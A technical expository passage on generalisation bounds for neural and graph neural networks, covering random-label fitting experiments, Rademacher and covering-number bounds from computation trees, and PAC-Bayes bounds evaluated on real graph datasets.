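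The usual way to make the class smaller is to limit the weights. Zhang and colleagues tested a mild version, weight decay, which penalises large weights during training. On CIFAR10, Inception and the simpler fully connected networks still fitted the random labels perfectly, but Alexnet no longer did. The weight decay people use in practice is therefore often too weak to reduce the complexity. Much stricter limits would reduce it, but they might also prevent the network from fitting the true labels.

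### Random-label prediction heads

A network trained on random labels is useless for its real task, so the experiment cannot show how noise-fitting and test accuracy are related within one network. Becker and Risse (2024), in *Learned Random Label Predictions as a Neural Network Complexity Metric*, measured both in the same network. They trained an image classifier on its true labels and also gave each training image a fixed random label. An additional output layer, the random-label prediction head, learned to predict the random label from the features the rest of the network computed. The error on the random labels adjusted only the head, so the classifier trained as usual.

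On CIFAR-100, an image dataset with 100 classes, the heads eventually predicted close to 100% of the random labels. The network had never trained on those labels, but its features still contained enough detail to identify individual images. Dropout, weight decay and label smoothing, which are commonly used to reduce overfitting, all lowered the heads' accuracy. In the 2026 version, Becker and colleagues attached a single head to a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, and it predicted about 70% of the random labels.

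The accuracy of a head cannot be used as R_S(F) in the theorem, because it depends on the trained features, and therefore on the true labels, while R_S(F) depends on neither. The formula 2a − 1 does not apply either, since the ImageNet experiment used 100,000 different random labels instead of two. The accuracy also varies with the number of random labels, because more labels mean a larger head. To connect head accuracy with R_S(F), Becker and colleagues trained entire networks of different widths on random labels. The results correlated strongly with those of the heads, so the heads are a reasonable way to rank networks by capacity.

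If a lower complexity led to better test results, then suppressing the memorisation should help. Both papers tried this with a regulariser, an additional training penalty that pushes the network towards features from which the head cannot recover the random labels. The penalty did reduce the accuracy of the heads, but test accuracy did not follow consistently:

| Source | Network | Data | Effect on test accuracy |
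|---|---|---|---|
| Becker and Risse | Convolutional network | CIFAR-100 | No improvement |
| Becker and colleagues | Vision transformer | ImageNet | Up 1.5 points, to 68.5% |
| Becker and colleagues | Convolutional network | CIFAR-100 | Fell |
| Becker and colleagues | Language model | Questions from Yahoo! Answers | No improvement |

Becker and colleagues suggest that memorisation helps when a dataset contains too few examples of some kinds of image. A network that has memorised a rare kind of bird can recognise a similar one later, even though it has seen too few to learn what they have in common. Their further experiments fit this explanation. On small subsets of ImageNet, the penalty no longer improved test accuracy. On a version of ImageNet with few examples of some classes, the network with the penalty failed to learn classes with fewer than 80 training images. The penalty helped when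 they deliberately mislabelled 10% of the training images, as expected, because a network can fit a wrong label only by memorising it.

Even the gain on ImageNet is hard to attribute to lower capacity. With the penalty on the last of the transformer's 12 layers, random-label accuracy fell in that layer but rose in layers 2 to 6. When Becker and colleagues applied the penalty to all 12 layers, random-label accuracy fell in all of them, but test accuracy did not improve. Becker and Risse had already found a different confound in their first version. The penalty acted partly like a higher learning rate, so it seemed to help when the learning rate was too low.

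### Random labels on graph datasets

Few published experiments train GNNs on random labels. The closest match to the procedure above is in *Graph Representational Learning* (Maskey, Paolino and colleagues, 2025), which used three sets of molecules with binary labels: MUTAGENICITY with 4,337 graphs, NCI109 with 4,127 and BZR with 405. They replaced a share of the training labels, from 0 to 100% in steps of 20 points, with labels drawn at random. They then trained a four-layer message-passing network on each version for up to 5,000 epochs, stopping early if it reached 99% training accuracy, and repeated every setting with five random seeds.

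The networks reached near-perfect training accuracy at every noise level, including on fully random labels. They needed moderately more passes over the training data at higher noise levels. Test accuracy fell as the noise increased and was at chance level when all the labels were random.

With two classes and fully random labels, each run is one draw in the Monte Carlo procedure. An accuracy of 99% corresponds to a correlation of 0.98, so the complexity of this class on these training sets is close to 1 and the theorem's limit on the error rate is vacuous. The result holds for the networks as Maskey and colleagues trained them. A class with strict weight limits could have a much lower complexity, but this experiment does not test one.

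Network width strongly affects how well a GNN fits random labels. Morris and colleagues (2023), in *WL meet VC*, trained three-layer GNNs on synthetic graphs with random class labels, for 100,000 passes and with 50 repetitions. On graphs with 70 nodes, networks of width 4 never exceeded 75% accuracy. Networks of width 64 and 256 fitted the labels almost completely, and width 256 still did so on graphs with 90 nodes. The result at width 4 may understate what those networks can fit, because narrow networks are often difficult to train and weights that training missed might fit more of the labels.

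A separate experiment in the same paper used the true labels of six real datasets and five-layer networks, so it gives an idea of what extra width does to test results:

| Dataset | Width | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ENZYMES | 4 | 31.0% | 25.3% |
| ENZYMES | 1,024 | 99.8% | 54.3% |
| MUTAGENICITY | 4 | 79.7% | 75.8% |
| MUTAGENICITY | 1,024 | 99.9% | 81.7% |

The gap between training and test accuracy grew with network width, from about 6 to 46 points on ENZYMES and from 4 to 18 on MUTAGENICITY, which is consistent with the higher capacity of wide networks. But the wide networks also had better test accuracy on all six datasets, so choosing the GNN with the least capacity to fit noise would have meant choosing the one with the lowest test accuracy.

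For labels on single nodes, *Memorization in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) scores how far a three-layer GNN memorises individual nodes, without training on random labels. On artificial graphs, the memorisation rate fell as neighbouring nodes shared a label more often, and it reached 0 when they always did. These scores depend on the true labels, so they are closer to the random-label heads than to R_S(F).

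Most work on the Rademacher complexity of GNNs derives bounds on it rather than measuring it. The bounds that Vasileiou and colleagues survey are formulas containing quantities such as the size of the weights. Carrasco, Deberaldini Netto and colleagues (2025), in *Rademacher Meets Colors*, derive a formula from the fact that a GNN cannot fit different random labels on graphs it cannot tell apart, and leave experiments to future work. Abbahaddou, Malliaros and colleagues (2025), in *Graph Neural Network Generalization with Gaussian Mixture Model Based Augmentation*, cite the study of human learners for the idea that Rademacher complexity measures the capacity to fit noise, but they too bound it with a theorem.

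There is good reason to prefer a formula, since it gives the upper limit that the theorem requires. But that limit can be far too high, and training on random labels is a way to check. If a formula gives 0.9 for a class, and networks trained within the same weight limits reach a correlation of 0.85 with random labels, the formula is nearly as tight as it can be. If they reach only 0.1, either the formula is loose or training has missed functions that fit the labels much better.

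## A bound for message-passing networks from their computation trees

*Generalization and Representational Limits of Graph Neural Networks* (Garg, Jegelka and Jaakkola, 2020) proves an upper bound on the Rademacher complexity of message-passing networks that classify whole graphs. The proof extends one from *On Generalization Bounds of a Family of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Chen, Li and Zhao, 2019) for recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and use the same weights at every step.

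The proof replaces each graph with a tree and bounds how much the network's output on a tree can change when the weights change slightly. It then counts how many noticeably different networks the weight limits allow, and uses that count to bound the Rademacher complexity.

### The network and the limits on its weights

One layer of the network computes

h′(v) = φ( W₁ · x(v) + W₂ · ρ( sum of g(h(u)) over all neighbours u of v ) )

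Here x(v) is the feature vector of node v and h(u) is the current vector of its neighbour u, both with r entries. W₁ and W₂ are r × r matrices of trainable weights, and φ, ρ and g are fixed functions. Every node and every layer uses the same W₁ and W₂. The proof relies on these limits:

- Every feature vector has length at most B_x.
- Every entry of φ's output lies between −b and b. The function tanh, which squashes any number into the range from −1 to 1, satisfies this with b = 1. ReLU does not satisfy it for any b.
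- φ, ρ and g map zero to zero and have Lipschitz constants C_φ, C_ρ and C_g.
- W₁ and W₂ have spectral norms of at most B₁ and B₂. The spectral norm is the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector.
- The final weights β have length at most B_β.

The readout computes a probability for each node by applying the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, to the inner product of β and h(v). The output f(G) is the average of these probabilities, and the network predicts "toxic" if f(G) is above 0.5. The paper's formula for f(G) is a plain sum, which Vasileiou and colleagues repeat in their survey, but the paper's text describes an average and the proof requires one. With a sum, a molecule of 30 atoms that each had a probability of 0.1 would get an output of 3, and the threshold of 0.5 would make no sense.

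The margin is 2f(G) − 1 for a toxic molecule and 1 − 2f(G) for a non-toxic one, so it lies between −1 and 1. Garg and colleagues apply the earlier section's margin loss, which has Lipschitz constant 1/γ. By the contraction lemma, the complexity of the loss class is at most 1/γ times the complexity of the class of margins. The rest of the proof bounds the complexity of the class of margins.

The running example is a small network with width r = 16 and L = 3 layers. Each atom has at most d = 4 neighbours, and there are m = 1,000 training molecules. γ and all the norms, Lipschitz constants and other limits in the list are 1.

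### From graphs to trees

After L layers, a node's vector depends only on the part of the graph within L steps of it. We can write this dependence as a tree, which Garg and colleagues call the local computation tree. The node is the root, its neighbours are the root's children, their neighbours are the next level, and so on for L levels.

With two message-passing layers, the tree for hydrogen in hydrogen cyanide has carbon as its only child, and carbon's children are hydrogen and nitrogen. Hydrogen appears twice because carbon's message to hydrogen contains hydrogen's earlier message to carbon. The tree for carbon has hydrogen and nitrogen as children, and each of them has carbon as its only child. In the running example, a tree can have up to 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 = 85 nodes.

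Since the readout is an average over nodes, f(G) is also the average output over the graph's trees. Suppose we draw one tree at random from each training molecule. For any fixed sequence of signs,

best agreement on the molecules ≤ average, over the draws, of the best agreement on the drawn trees

On the left, we must use the same weights for all the trees of every molecule. On the right, we may choose new weights for each draw, so the right side is at least as large. Averaging over the signs shows that the complexity on graphs is at most the expected complexity on trees. A bound that holds for every possible set of m trees therefore also holds for the molecules.

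We need to apply the contraction lemma before this step because the step requires an average over trees. The margin is such an average, but the margin loss is not, since the loss of an average differs from the average of the losses. The step removes the size of the graph from the bound, so the bound is the same for molecules with ten atoms as for molecules with 1,000 if the maximum degree is the same. With a sum as the readout, the contraction lemma would add a factor equal to the number of nodes in the largest graph.

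The network adds the neighbours' vectors at every level of the tree, so their order does not matter. Garg and colleagues note that without this property, the bound would depend on the worst possible ordering at each node. They expect a worse bound for networks that number each node's neighbours and treat them differently, but leave the details to future work.

### How far the output moves when the weights change

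Take two networks with the same architecture but different weights, and run both on the same tree. Let Δ_L be the distance between the two vectors they produce at the root. The vectors can differ because W₁ treats the root's features differently, because W₂ treats the incoming message differently, or because the message itself has changed further down the tree. Adding up the three effects gives

Δ_L ≤ C_φ · B_x · ‖W₁ − W₁′‖ + C_φ · R̄ · ‖W₂ − W₂′‖ + C · d · Δ_(L−1)

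R̄ is the largest possible length of the aggregated message. Garg and colleagues call C = C_ρ · C_g · C_φ · B₂ the percolation complexity. It limits how much of a change in one child's vector can reach its parent. A parent has up to d children, so a change can grow by a factor of up to Cd at each level.

Applying the inequality once for each layer gives

Δ_L ≤ M · (B_x · ‖W₁ − W₁′‖ + R̄ · ‖W₂ − W₂′‖)

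M = C_φ · (1 + Cd + (Cd)² + … + (Cd)^(L−1))

In the example, Cd is 4, so M = 1 + 4 + 16 = 21. This is also the number of tree nodes at which the network applies its weights, since the 64 leaves only supply features. If Cd is above 1, M grows exponentially with the number of layers.

The same recursion would also make the message length R̄ grow exponentially, but the limit on φ prevents this. No vector can be longer than b√r, which is 4 in the example, so the combined message from four children has length at most 16, compared with 84 under the recursion alone.

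The final weights can also change. If β moves to β′, the probability at the root moves by at most

Z · ‖β − β′‖ + B_β · Δ_L

where Z = C_φ · B₁ · B_x + C_φ · B₂ · R̄ is an upper limit on the length of the root's vector. In the example, Z = 1 + 16 = 17.

If a layer used the node's current vector h(v) instead of its original features, as in the hydrogen cyanide example, a change in that vector would also pass through W₁. The growth factor per level would then be Cd + C_φB₁, or 5 instead of 4 in the running example.

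### Covering numbers

The weights are continuous, so the class contains infinitely many networks, but most of them are nearly identical to others in the class. The covering number N(ε) is the size of the smallest set of functions such that every function in the class is within ε of a member of the set.

For a single weight between −1 and 1, the ten values −0.9, −0.7, …, 0.9 cover the whole range to within 0.1. Two weights need 100 pairs of values, and k weights need 10ᵏ combinations, or 100ᵏ to cover the range to within 0.01. The logarithm of the covering number is therefore proportional to the number of weights, but it only doubles when the precision goes from 0.1 to 0.01.

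The network has r weights in β and r² in each of the two matrices. That makes 2r² + r, or 528 in the example, and the number of layers does not change it because all layers use the same matrices. Garg and colleagues round this up to 3r², which is 768. They cover β, W₁ and W₂ separately, each finely enough to move the probability by at most ε/3, and multiply the sizes of the three covers:

ln N(ε) ≤ 3r² · ln(1 + 6A/ε)

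A = B_β · max{ Z, M√r · max{B_x · B₁, R̄ · B₂} }

In the example, A is 21 · 4 · 16 = 1,344. Covering all the probabilities to within 0.1 gives ln N of about 8,700. M grows exponentially but appears only inside the logarithm, so sensitive networks need a finer cover of the weights, but their bound is not dramatically larger.

### Dudley's entropy integral

The next step uses covering numbers to bound the complexity. A class of N functions with outputs between −1 and 1 has complexity at most √(2 ln N / m). One function's agreement with random signs is typically around 1/√m, and choosing the best of N functions raises this by a factor of at most about √(2 ln N).

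For an infinite class, we can replace each function with its nearest neighbour in a cover and add the error this causes. A coarse cover has few functions but a large error, and a fine one the reverse. Dudley's entropy integral combines covers of every fineness. It starts with a coarse approximation of each function and adds corrections from finer and finer covers. The finer covers contain more functions, but the corrections they supply are smaller. If all outputs lie between −e and e, adding up the stages gives

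complexity ≤ 4α + (12/√m) · ∫ √(ln N(ε)) dε, with ε running from α to 2e

where α is the fineness at which we stop.

Garg and colleagues do not evaluate the integral exactly. They replace the integrand with its largest value, at the fine end, and multiply by the full width 2e. For e they use B_β · Z, which is a limit on the size of the score before the sigmoid function. The result is their Proposition 7:

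R(loss class) ≤ 4/(γm) + (24 · r · B_β · Z / (γ√m)) · √(3 ln Q)

with

- Q = 24 · B_β · √m · max{ Z, M√r · max{B_x · B₁, R̄ · B₂} }
- M = C_φ · ((Cd)^L − 1) / (Cd − 1)
- Z = C_φ · B₁ · B_x + C_φ · B₂ · R̄
- R̄ ≤ C_ρ · C_g · d · min{ b√r, B₁ · B_x · M }
- C = C_ρ · C_g · C_φ · B₂

M is the closed form of the sum from the previous step, and it equals C_φ · L when Cd = 1. Strictly, Q should contain m instead of √m, because Dudley's integral uses distance over the whole sample, which requires a finer cover than the one in the proof. The correction is inside a logarithm and raises the bound in the example by only 12%.

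### What the bound gives for a small network

In the example, Q is 24 · 31.6 · 1,344, or about 1.0 million, and √(3 ln Q) is 6.44. The bound on the complexity is then

24 · 16 · 17 · 6.44 / 31.6 ≈ 1,330

The complexity of a class of losses between 0 and 1 cannot exceed 0.5, so the bound is more than 2,600 times the largest possible value. The generalisation theorem doubles this bound and adds the confidence term, giving a vacuous limit of about 2,660 on the error rate.

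More data helps only slowly. The table keeps the network the same and increases the number of training graphs.

| Training graphs | Complexity term, 2 · R(loss class) |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2,660 |
| 1 million | 94 |
| 1 billion | 3.3 |
| 10 billion | 1.06 |
| 1 trillion | 0.11 |

The bound drops below 1 at about 11 billion graphs, and only for a network with zero margin loss on all of them. Guaranteeing an error rate below 50% would take about 46 billion graphs.

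Setting γ = 1 also makes the bound smaller. Margins cannot exceed 1, so at this threshold a correct prediction counts as a partial error unless every node has a probability of exactly 0 or 1. With γ = 0.1, confident correct predictions no longer count as partial errors, but the bound rises to 13,300.

Other bounds for GNNs have similar problems. *Unifying Graph Neural Networks Through a Common Layer Equation* (2026) describes existing bounds, including those based on Rademacher complexity, as often vacuous, and adds that they do not identify which structural properties of graphs determine the error on new data.

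### Where the 1,330 comes from

| Factor | Value | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 24 | The 12 in Dudley's integral, doubled because outputs run from −e to e |
| r | 16 | Square root of r², the size of each weight matrix |
| Z | 17 | Limit on the score before the sigmoid function |
| √(3 ln Q) | 6.44 | Fineness of the cover, including the growth M |
| 1/√m | 1/31.6 | Number of training graphs |

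The factor Z is avoidable. The sigmoid function keeps the probability between 0 and 1, so the margin lies between −1 and 1 whatever the score, and e can be 1 instead of 17. With this change and an exact calculation of the integral, the bound falls to about 69.

Even Dudley's integral is a poor choice for a network this small, because its constant is large. We can instead use the single cover from above, which approximates every probability to within 0.1 and has ln N of about 8,700. The formula for finite classes gives √(2 · 8,700 / 1,000) ≈ 4.2. The approximation error adds 0.2, since margins change twice as fast as probabilities, so the bound is 4.4.

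This bound is still vacuous with 1,000 molecules, but with finer covers it drops below the threshold at fewer than 100,000 graphs instead of 11 billion. Most of the 1,330 is therefore an artefact of the proof. A bound that counts weights still cannot be small here, because the network has 528 weights and there are only 1,000 molecules. Later work, covered in the next section, obtained smaller values with PAC-Bayesian methods.

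Boundedness of φ matters much more than these constants once networks get deeper. Without a limit b, the vectors can grow by a factor of Cd per layer, and this growth enters Z directly instead of through a logarithm:

| Layers | Proposition 7 with tanh, b = 1 | Same formula with no limit b, as for ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,330 | about 7,000 |
| 6 | about 1,520 | about 560,000 |

### Three regimes, and the comparison with recurrent networks

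Garg and colleagues summarise Proposition 7 in three cases, where the percolation complexity C is below, equal to or above 1/d. The table's rates omit constants and logarithmic factors. The last column gives the value of the full formula for the running example with B₂ = 1/8, 1/4 and 1.

| Percolation complexity | GNN | Recurrent network | Running example |
|---|---|---|---|
| C < 1/d | rd / (γ√m) | r / (γ√m) | about 120 |
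| C = 1/d | rdL / (γ√m) | rL / (γ√m) | about 270 |
| C > 1/d | rd√(rL) / (γ√m) | r√(rL) / (γ√m) | about 1,330 |

The rates for recurrent networks come from Chen and colleagues, and L is the sequence length. Their three cases depend on whether the spectral norm of the recurrent weights is below, equal to or above 1.

When C is below 1/d, the effect of a change shrinks at every level of the tree, so M stays below a fixed limit and depth hardly matters. When C equals 1/d, every level contributes equally and M grows in proportion to L. When C is above 1/d, M grows exponentially, but the limit b√r on the vectors replaces M in R̄, so M remains only under the logarithm. The logarithm of M is proportional to L, which produces the √L in the bound.

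Garg and colleagues attribute the extra factor d to the branching of trees, since a sequence has only one path, but the factor is unnecessary in the top two rows under their own formula. Substituting R̄ into Z gives Z = C_φB₁B_x + Cd · min{b√r, B₁B_xM}, so the degree affects Z only through the product Cd. If Cd is at most 1, Z does not increase with the degree, and the GNN rates match those for recurrent networks. In the bottom row, the factor d disappears if we use the fact that no vector is longer than b√r, which limits Z to 4 in the example.

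A small C has a drawback that the table does not show. Chen and colleagues point out that a recurrent network with a spectral norm below 1 has limited ability to represent its input, because its internal state fades as the sequence gets longer. In a GNN with Cd = 0.5, the influence of everything three steps away shrinks to at most an eighth. Training may not produce such small norms anyway. Chen and colleagues trained a recurrent network with 128 hidden units on Wikipedia text, and its recurrent weights had a spectral norm of 2.68, well into the third regime. The threshold for a GNN is 1/d, which is lower than the recurrent network's threshold of 1. For a maximum degree of 4, it is 0.25.

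Summaries of the result tend to cover only one regime. Ayday and colleagues give the complexity as width times depth times degree, divided by √m, which is the rate for C = 1/d without the margin. Because the denominator is √m, the number of graphs m has to exceed the square of the whole product for a low estimation error, whereas they conclude that it has to be much larger than width times depth. In the example, width times depth is 16 · 3 = 48, while the square of the whole product is (16 · 3 · 4)², or about 37,000.

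### The comparison with VC dimension

Before 2020, the main generalisation results for GNNs used the VC dimension. Scarselli, Tsoi and Hagenbuchner (2018), in *The Vapnik-Chervonenkis dimension of graph and recursive neural networks*, bounded it for an early type of GNN, on tasks where a single designated node determines the label. Their upper bounds were comparable to those for recurrent networks, although they had expected that the VC dimension might be larger for graphs because graphs are a more general form of data than sequences.

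When the number of hidden units equals r, their bound on the VC dimension grows as r⁶N², where N is the largest number of nodes in any input graph, so the bound on the generalisation gap grows as r³N/√m. In Garg and colleagues' third regime, the Rademacher bound on the gap grows as r^1.5 · d · √L/√m. Doubling r multiplies the VC-based bound by 8 and the Rademacher bound by about 2.8. N can also be much larger than d. In a social network, N would be the number of people and d the number of contacts of the best-connected person.

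This improvement is in growth rates, and both results are far from useful at realistic sizes. For width 16 and molecules of up to 30 atoms, r⁶N² is about 15 billion before any constants. Vasileiou and colleagues note that a VC bound is meaningful only if the number of samples is much larger than the VC dimension. They also report that D'Inverno and colleagues (2024) extended the VC analysis to modern message-passing networks, with upper bounds that grow with the square of the number of nodes and the fourth power of the number of layers.

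Garg and colleagues call their result the first data-dependent generalisation bound for message-passing networks. It depends on the training graphs only through the largest degree and the longest feature vector, so Proposition 7 can give the same value for 1,000 copies of one molecule as for 1,000 different molecules, although the copies have a far lower complexity. Carrasco and colleagues later tightened Dudley's integral by accounting for how many training graphs the network can tell apart.

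### Inserting the norms of a trained network

Proposition 7 needs values for B₁ and B₂. Garg and colleagues remark that nobody has to choose them in advance, because one can use the spectral norms of the learned weights. This would let a chemist train a network without restrictions, measure its two norms and put them into the formula.

The generalisation theorem does not allow this directly, because it requires a class that is independent of the sample, and the learned norms depend on the sample.

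To fix this, the chemist can again list the classes beforehand and divide δ among them, which is called a union bound. The list might use 100 limits for each norm, from about 0.01 to 100, each 10% larger than the last. That makes 10,000 classes, each with a failure probability of δ/10,000. After training, the chemist rounds each of the two learned norms up to the next limit on the list.

Rounding raises each norm by at most 10%. For 1,000 molecules and δ = 0.05, the confidence term rises from 0.13 to 0.24. This increase is negligible next to a complexity term of 2,660, so the remark is a small gap in the argument and does not undermine the result. It would matter for a bound that was close to being useful, because an extra 0.11 could push the guaranteed error rate above 50%. The same procedure works for B_β and γ but needs a longer list.

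### Networks that take positions into account

Many molecular models also use the three-dimensional positions of the atoms. Equivariant GNNs handle these positions so that rotating or shifting the molecule rotates or shifts the predicted positions in the same way. Karczewski, Souza and Garg (2024), in *On the Generalization of Equivariant Graph Neural Networks*, proved the first generalisation bound for a widely used type of equivariant GNN. Vasileiou and colleagues describe this result as an extension of the 2020 analysis.

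The bound depends on a weighted sum of the logarithms of the weight matrices' spectral norms. According to Karczewski and colleagues, the norms of the early layers may affect generalisation more than those of the last layers. Based on this, they designed a regulariser that penalises the spectral norms, and they report that it was effective on real datasets.

They also found that the theoretical gaps correlated highly with the measured ones. This supports using spectral norms to compare or regularise networks, because a bound can rank networks correctly even if every value is far too high. The correlation alone does not make the bound a guarantee for any one network.

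## How large the bounds are on real graph datasets

The value 1,330 came from an invented network whose norms all equal 1. Liao, Urtasun and Zemel (2020), in *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Generalization Bounds for Graph Neural Networks*, trained real networks, measured their norms and put them into Garg and colleagues' formula. They also derived their own bound with a different method, PAC-Bayes, and computed it for the same networks.

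### Adding noise to the weights

PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") cover a distribution over networks instead of a single network. Before seeing any data, a chemist chooses a distribution over the weights, the prior P. After training, the chemist chooses a second distribution, the posterior Q, which may depend on the data in any way. With probability at least 1 − δ, every Q satisfies

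expected loss of Q ≤ training loss of Q + √( (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2m/δ)) / (2(m − 1)) )

The loss of Q is the average loss of networks drawn from Q. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(Q‖P), measures how far Q is from P and is 0 if they are identical. It serves the same purpose as Rademacher complexity in the earlier theorem.

P usually gives every weight a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, and Q has the same standard deviation but is centred on the trained weights w. The divergence is then |w|²/(2σ²), where |w| is the Euclidean norm of the weights. With |w| = 10 and σ = 0.1, the divergence is 5,000, and the square root for 1,000 molecules and δ = 0.05 is 1.58. With σ = 1, the divergence is 50 and the square root is 0.17. A network that tolerates more noise in its weights therefore gets a better bound.

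The chemist wants a guarantee for the trained network itself, without the noise. Liao and colleagues use a lemma from earlier work on ordinary neural networks. If the noise changes every output by less than γ/4 with probability above one half, the error rate of the trained network is at most the share of training graphs with a margin of γ or less, plus a slightly larger square root. The remaining task is to find the largest σ that passes this test. Liao and colleagues do this by following a change in the weights through the layers, much as Garg and colleagues do on their trees. Without constants and logarithms, and in the case they met in practice, the result grows as

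(L + 1) · √r · B_x · |w| · (B₁ · B_β · M)^(1 + 1/(L+1)) / (γ√m)

where M is the same sum over layers as in the tree-based bound. The two bounds scale as follows for networks with ReLU, which puts no limit b on the vectors:

| Quantity | Tree-based Rademacher bound | PAC-Bayes bound |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum degree d | d^L · √(L ln d) | d^((L−1)(L+2)/(L+1)), which is below d^L |
| Width r | r · √(ln r) | √(r ln r) |
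| Weight norms | B₁ · B_β · C · M, times a logarithmic factor | (B₁ · B_β · M)^(1 + 1/(L+1)) · \|w\| |

With three layers, the PAC-Bayes bound grows as d^2.5 instead of d³. At width 128, its term in the second row is smaller by a factor of √128, or about 11. A larger |w| can offset some of this advantage, because a 128 × 128 matrix with spectral norm 1 can contribute up to √128 to |w|. Liao and colleagues say that the terms in the last row can only be compared by measuring trained networks.

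### Four real datasets and six synthetic ones

PROTEINS contains graphs of protein structures. In IMDB-BINARY and IMDB-MULTI, the nodes are actors, an edge connects two actors who appeared in the same film, and the label is the genre. COLLAB contains networks of scientists and their co-authors, and the label is the research field. Liao and colleagues used 90% of the graphs for training. Their graph neural networks had width 128 and used ReLU for φ and tanh for ρ and g. They trained each one for 50 passes over the data and repeated every setting three times.

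The table gives the complexity term of each bound, including its constants. Liao and colleagues published natural logarithms, which are converted back here. They also count the readout as a layer, but the layer counts in the table include only message-passing layers.

| Dataset | Maximum degree | Training graphs | Tree-based, 1 layer | PAC-Bayes, 1 layer | Tree-based, 3 layers | PAC-Bayes, 3 layers |
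|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROTEINS | 25 | 1,002 | 1.3 × 10⁵ | 4.7 × 10³ | 2.8 × 10¹⁰ | 4.0 × 10⁹ |
| IMDB-MULTI | 88 | 1,350 | 1.7 × 10⁷ | 4.2 × 10⁶ | 1.0 × 10¹³ | 2.1 × 10¹² |
| IMDB-BINARY | 135 | 900 | 3.5 × 10⁷ | 5.1 × 10⁶ | 4.2 × 10¹³ | 6.7 × 10¹² |
| COLLAB | 491 | 4,500 | 1.7 × 10⁹ | 2.6 × 10⁸ | 6.6 × 10¹⁷ | 3.2 × 10¹⁷ |

Every entry is vacuous, as Liao and colleagues acknowledge. The smallest, 4,700, would fall below 1 with about 22 billion training graphs, if the norms stayed the same.

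The PAC-Bayes bound is smaller in all eight comparisons. Liao and colleagues write that its advantage generally increases with the maximum degree, and in most cases with the number of layers. This is true of the difference between the two bounds, but their ratio mostly falls as either increases. With one layer, the tree-based bound is 28 times larger on PROTEINS and 7 times larger on COLLAB, which has by far the higher degree. With three layers, the ratios fall to 7 and 2. The degree and width rows of the scaling table suggest an advantage of a factor of more than 200 on COLLAB, so the weight norms must offset most of it.

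The synthetic datasets each contain 200 random graphs with 100 nodes, and Liao and colleagues assigned the labels by coin flip. They trained on 180 graphs from each set for 200 passes. In four of the six sets, every pair of nodes has the same chance of an edge, and the table shows the sparsest and densest of these four. The other two sets divide the nodes into groups, and the chance of an edge depends on which groups the two nodes belong to.

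| Layers | Tree-based, maximum degree 25 | PAC-Bayes, maximum degree 25 | Tree-based, maximum degree 87 | PAC-Bayes, maximum degree 87 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 × 10⁷ | 4.8 × 10⁶ | 9.3 × 10⁷ | 2.4 × 10⁶ |
| 3 | 1.3 × 10¹² | 5.3 × 10¹¹ | 4.1 × 10¹³ | 7.9 × 10¹² |
| 5 | 1.3 × 10¹⁶ | 1.0 × 10¹⁶ | 5.1 × 10¹⁸ | 2.2 × 10¹⁸ |
| 7 | 2.0 × 10²⁰ | 2.1 × 10²⁰ | 8.2 × 10²³ | 5.5 × 10²³ |

If the labels are assigned by coin flip, any network gets half of all new graphs wrong, so the true gap in error rate is at most 0.5. The PAC-Bayes bound is the larger of the two only on the sparse set with a seven-layer network.

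In Liao and colleagues' definition, a one-layer network never uses the edges, because every node vector starts at zero and so the first round of messages is also zero. The degree also drops out of the PAC-Bayes formula in this case, because M is 1, but it remains in the tree-based formula. Larger weights, longer feature vectors or a smaller γ must therefore explain why the one-layer PAC-Bayes bound is 55,000 times larger on COLLAB than on PROTEINS.

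Much of the growth with depth is avoidable, at least for the tree-based bound. In these networks, the combined message passes through ρ = tanh before the update uses it. None of its 128 entries can exceed 1 in size, so its length R̄ is at most √128, or about 11.3, at any depth and degree. Liao and colleagues leave out limits of this kind because they use ReLU for φ, which is unbounded. Without such a limit, R̄ grows as d^L. For three layers, COLLAB's degree and number of training graphs, and γ and all the norms set to 1, the tree-based bound is about 1.2 × 10¹¹ without the limit on R̄ and about 9,700 with it. The limit makes the bound about 12 million times smaller, but both values are vacuous.

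### The diffusion matrix in place of the maximum degree

A single well-connected node sets the maximum degree for a whole dataset. Ju, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization in Graph Neural Networks*, replace the maximum degree with the spectral norm, or largest singular value, of the diffusion matrix P_G. This matrix has one row and one column per node, and multiplying by it aggregates for all nodes at once. If nodes add up their neighbours' vectors, P_G is the adjacency matrix, which has a 1 for each pair of neighbours and 0 elsewhere. Its spectral norm is never above the maximum degree. For the three-atom chain of hydrogen cyanide, the spectral norm is √2, or about 1.41, and the maximum degree is 2. For a hub with 100 neighbours and no other edges, the spectral norm is 10 and the maximum degree is 100.

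Ju and colleagues also use a PAC-Bayes argument, but they measure the effect of noise through the second derivatives of the loss. This requires smooth activation functions such as tanh. Their bound grows as

‖X‖ · ‖P_G‖^L · (product of the layers' weight norms) / √m

where ‖X‖ is the spectral norm of the matrix of all node features in a graph.

The improvement is largest for graph convolutional networks (GCNs), which scale each message down according to the degrees of the two nodes. The spectral norm of their diffusion matrix is at most 1, so the factor for the graph drops out of the bound. Liao and colleagues' bound for GCNs contains the factor (d + 1)^(L/2), which is about 11,000 for three layers on COLLAB.

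For networks that add up messages, the gain from using the spectral norm instead of the maximum degree depends on the dataset. Ju and colleagues describe the spectral norms as orders of magnitude smaller than the maximum degrees on real graphs, but the gain is limited on COLLAB. One of its graphs has 80,727 edges and at most 492 nodes, so its average degree is at least about 160, even if each edge is counted twice. The spectral norm of an adjacency matrix is never below the average degree. Replacing the largest possible degree, 491, with 160 therefore reduces a three-layer bound by a factor of at most about 30, which matters little for a bound of 10¹⁷. The factor ‖X‖ can also cancel part of the gain, because for a graph with n nodes it can be up to √n times larger than the length of the longest feature vector, which Liao and colleagues use.

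Ju and colleagues computed all three bounds for GCNs and message-passing networks with one, three and five layers on the two IMDB datasets and COLLAB. Their own bound was consistently the smallest. They still call this type of bound vacuous for deep networks, and the measured generalisation gaps grew more slowly with depth than the theory suggests.

They also prove a lower bound with the same dependence on ‖P_G‖^L and the weight norms. In their example, every input is the same complete graph with the same features, and the label is a coin flip. The network therefore gives the same output for every input. Its logistic loss is large when the output and the label disagree, so its training loss depends on the share of each label in the training set, which varies by chance. With probability at least 0.1, the gap between expected and training loss is at least proportional to ‖P_G‖^L times the weight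 norms, divided by √m.

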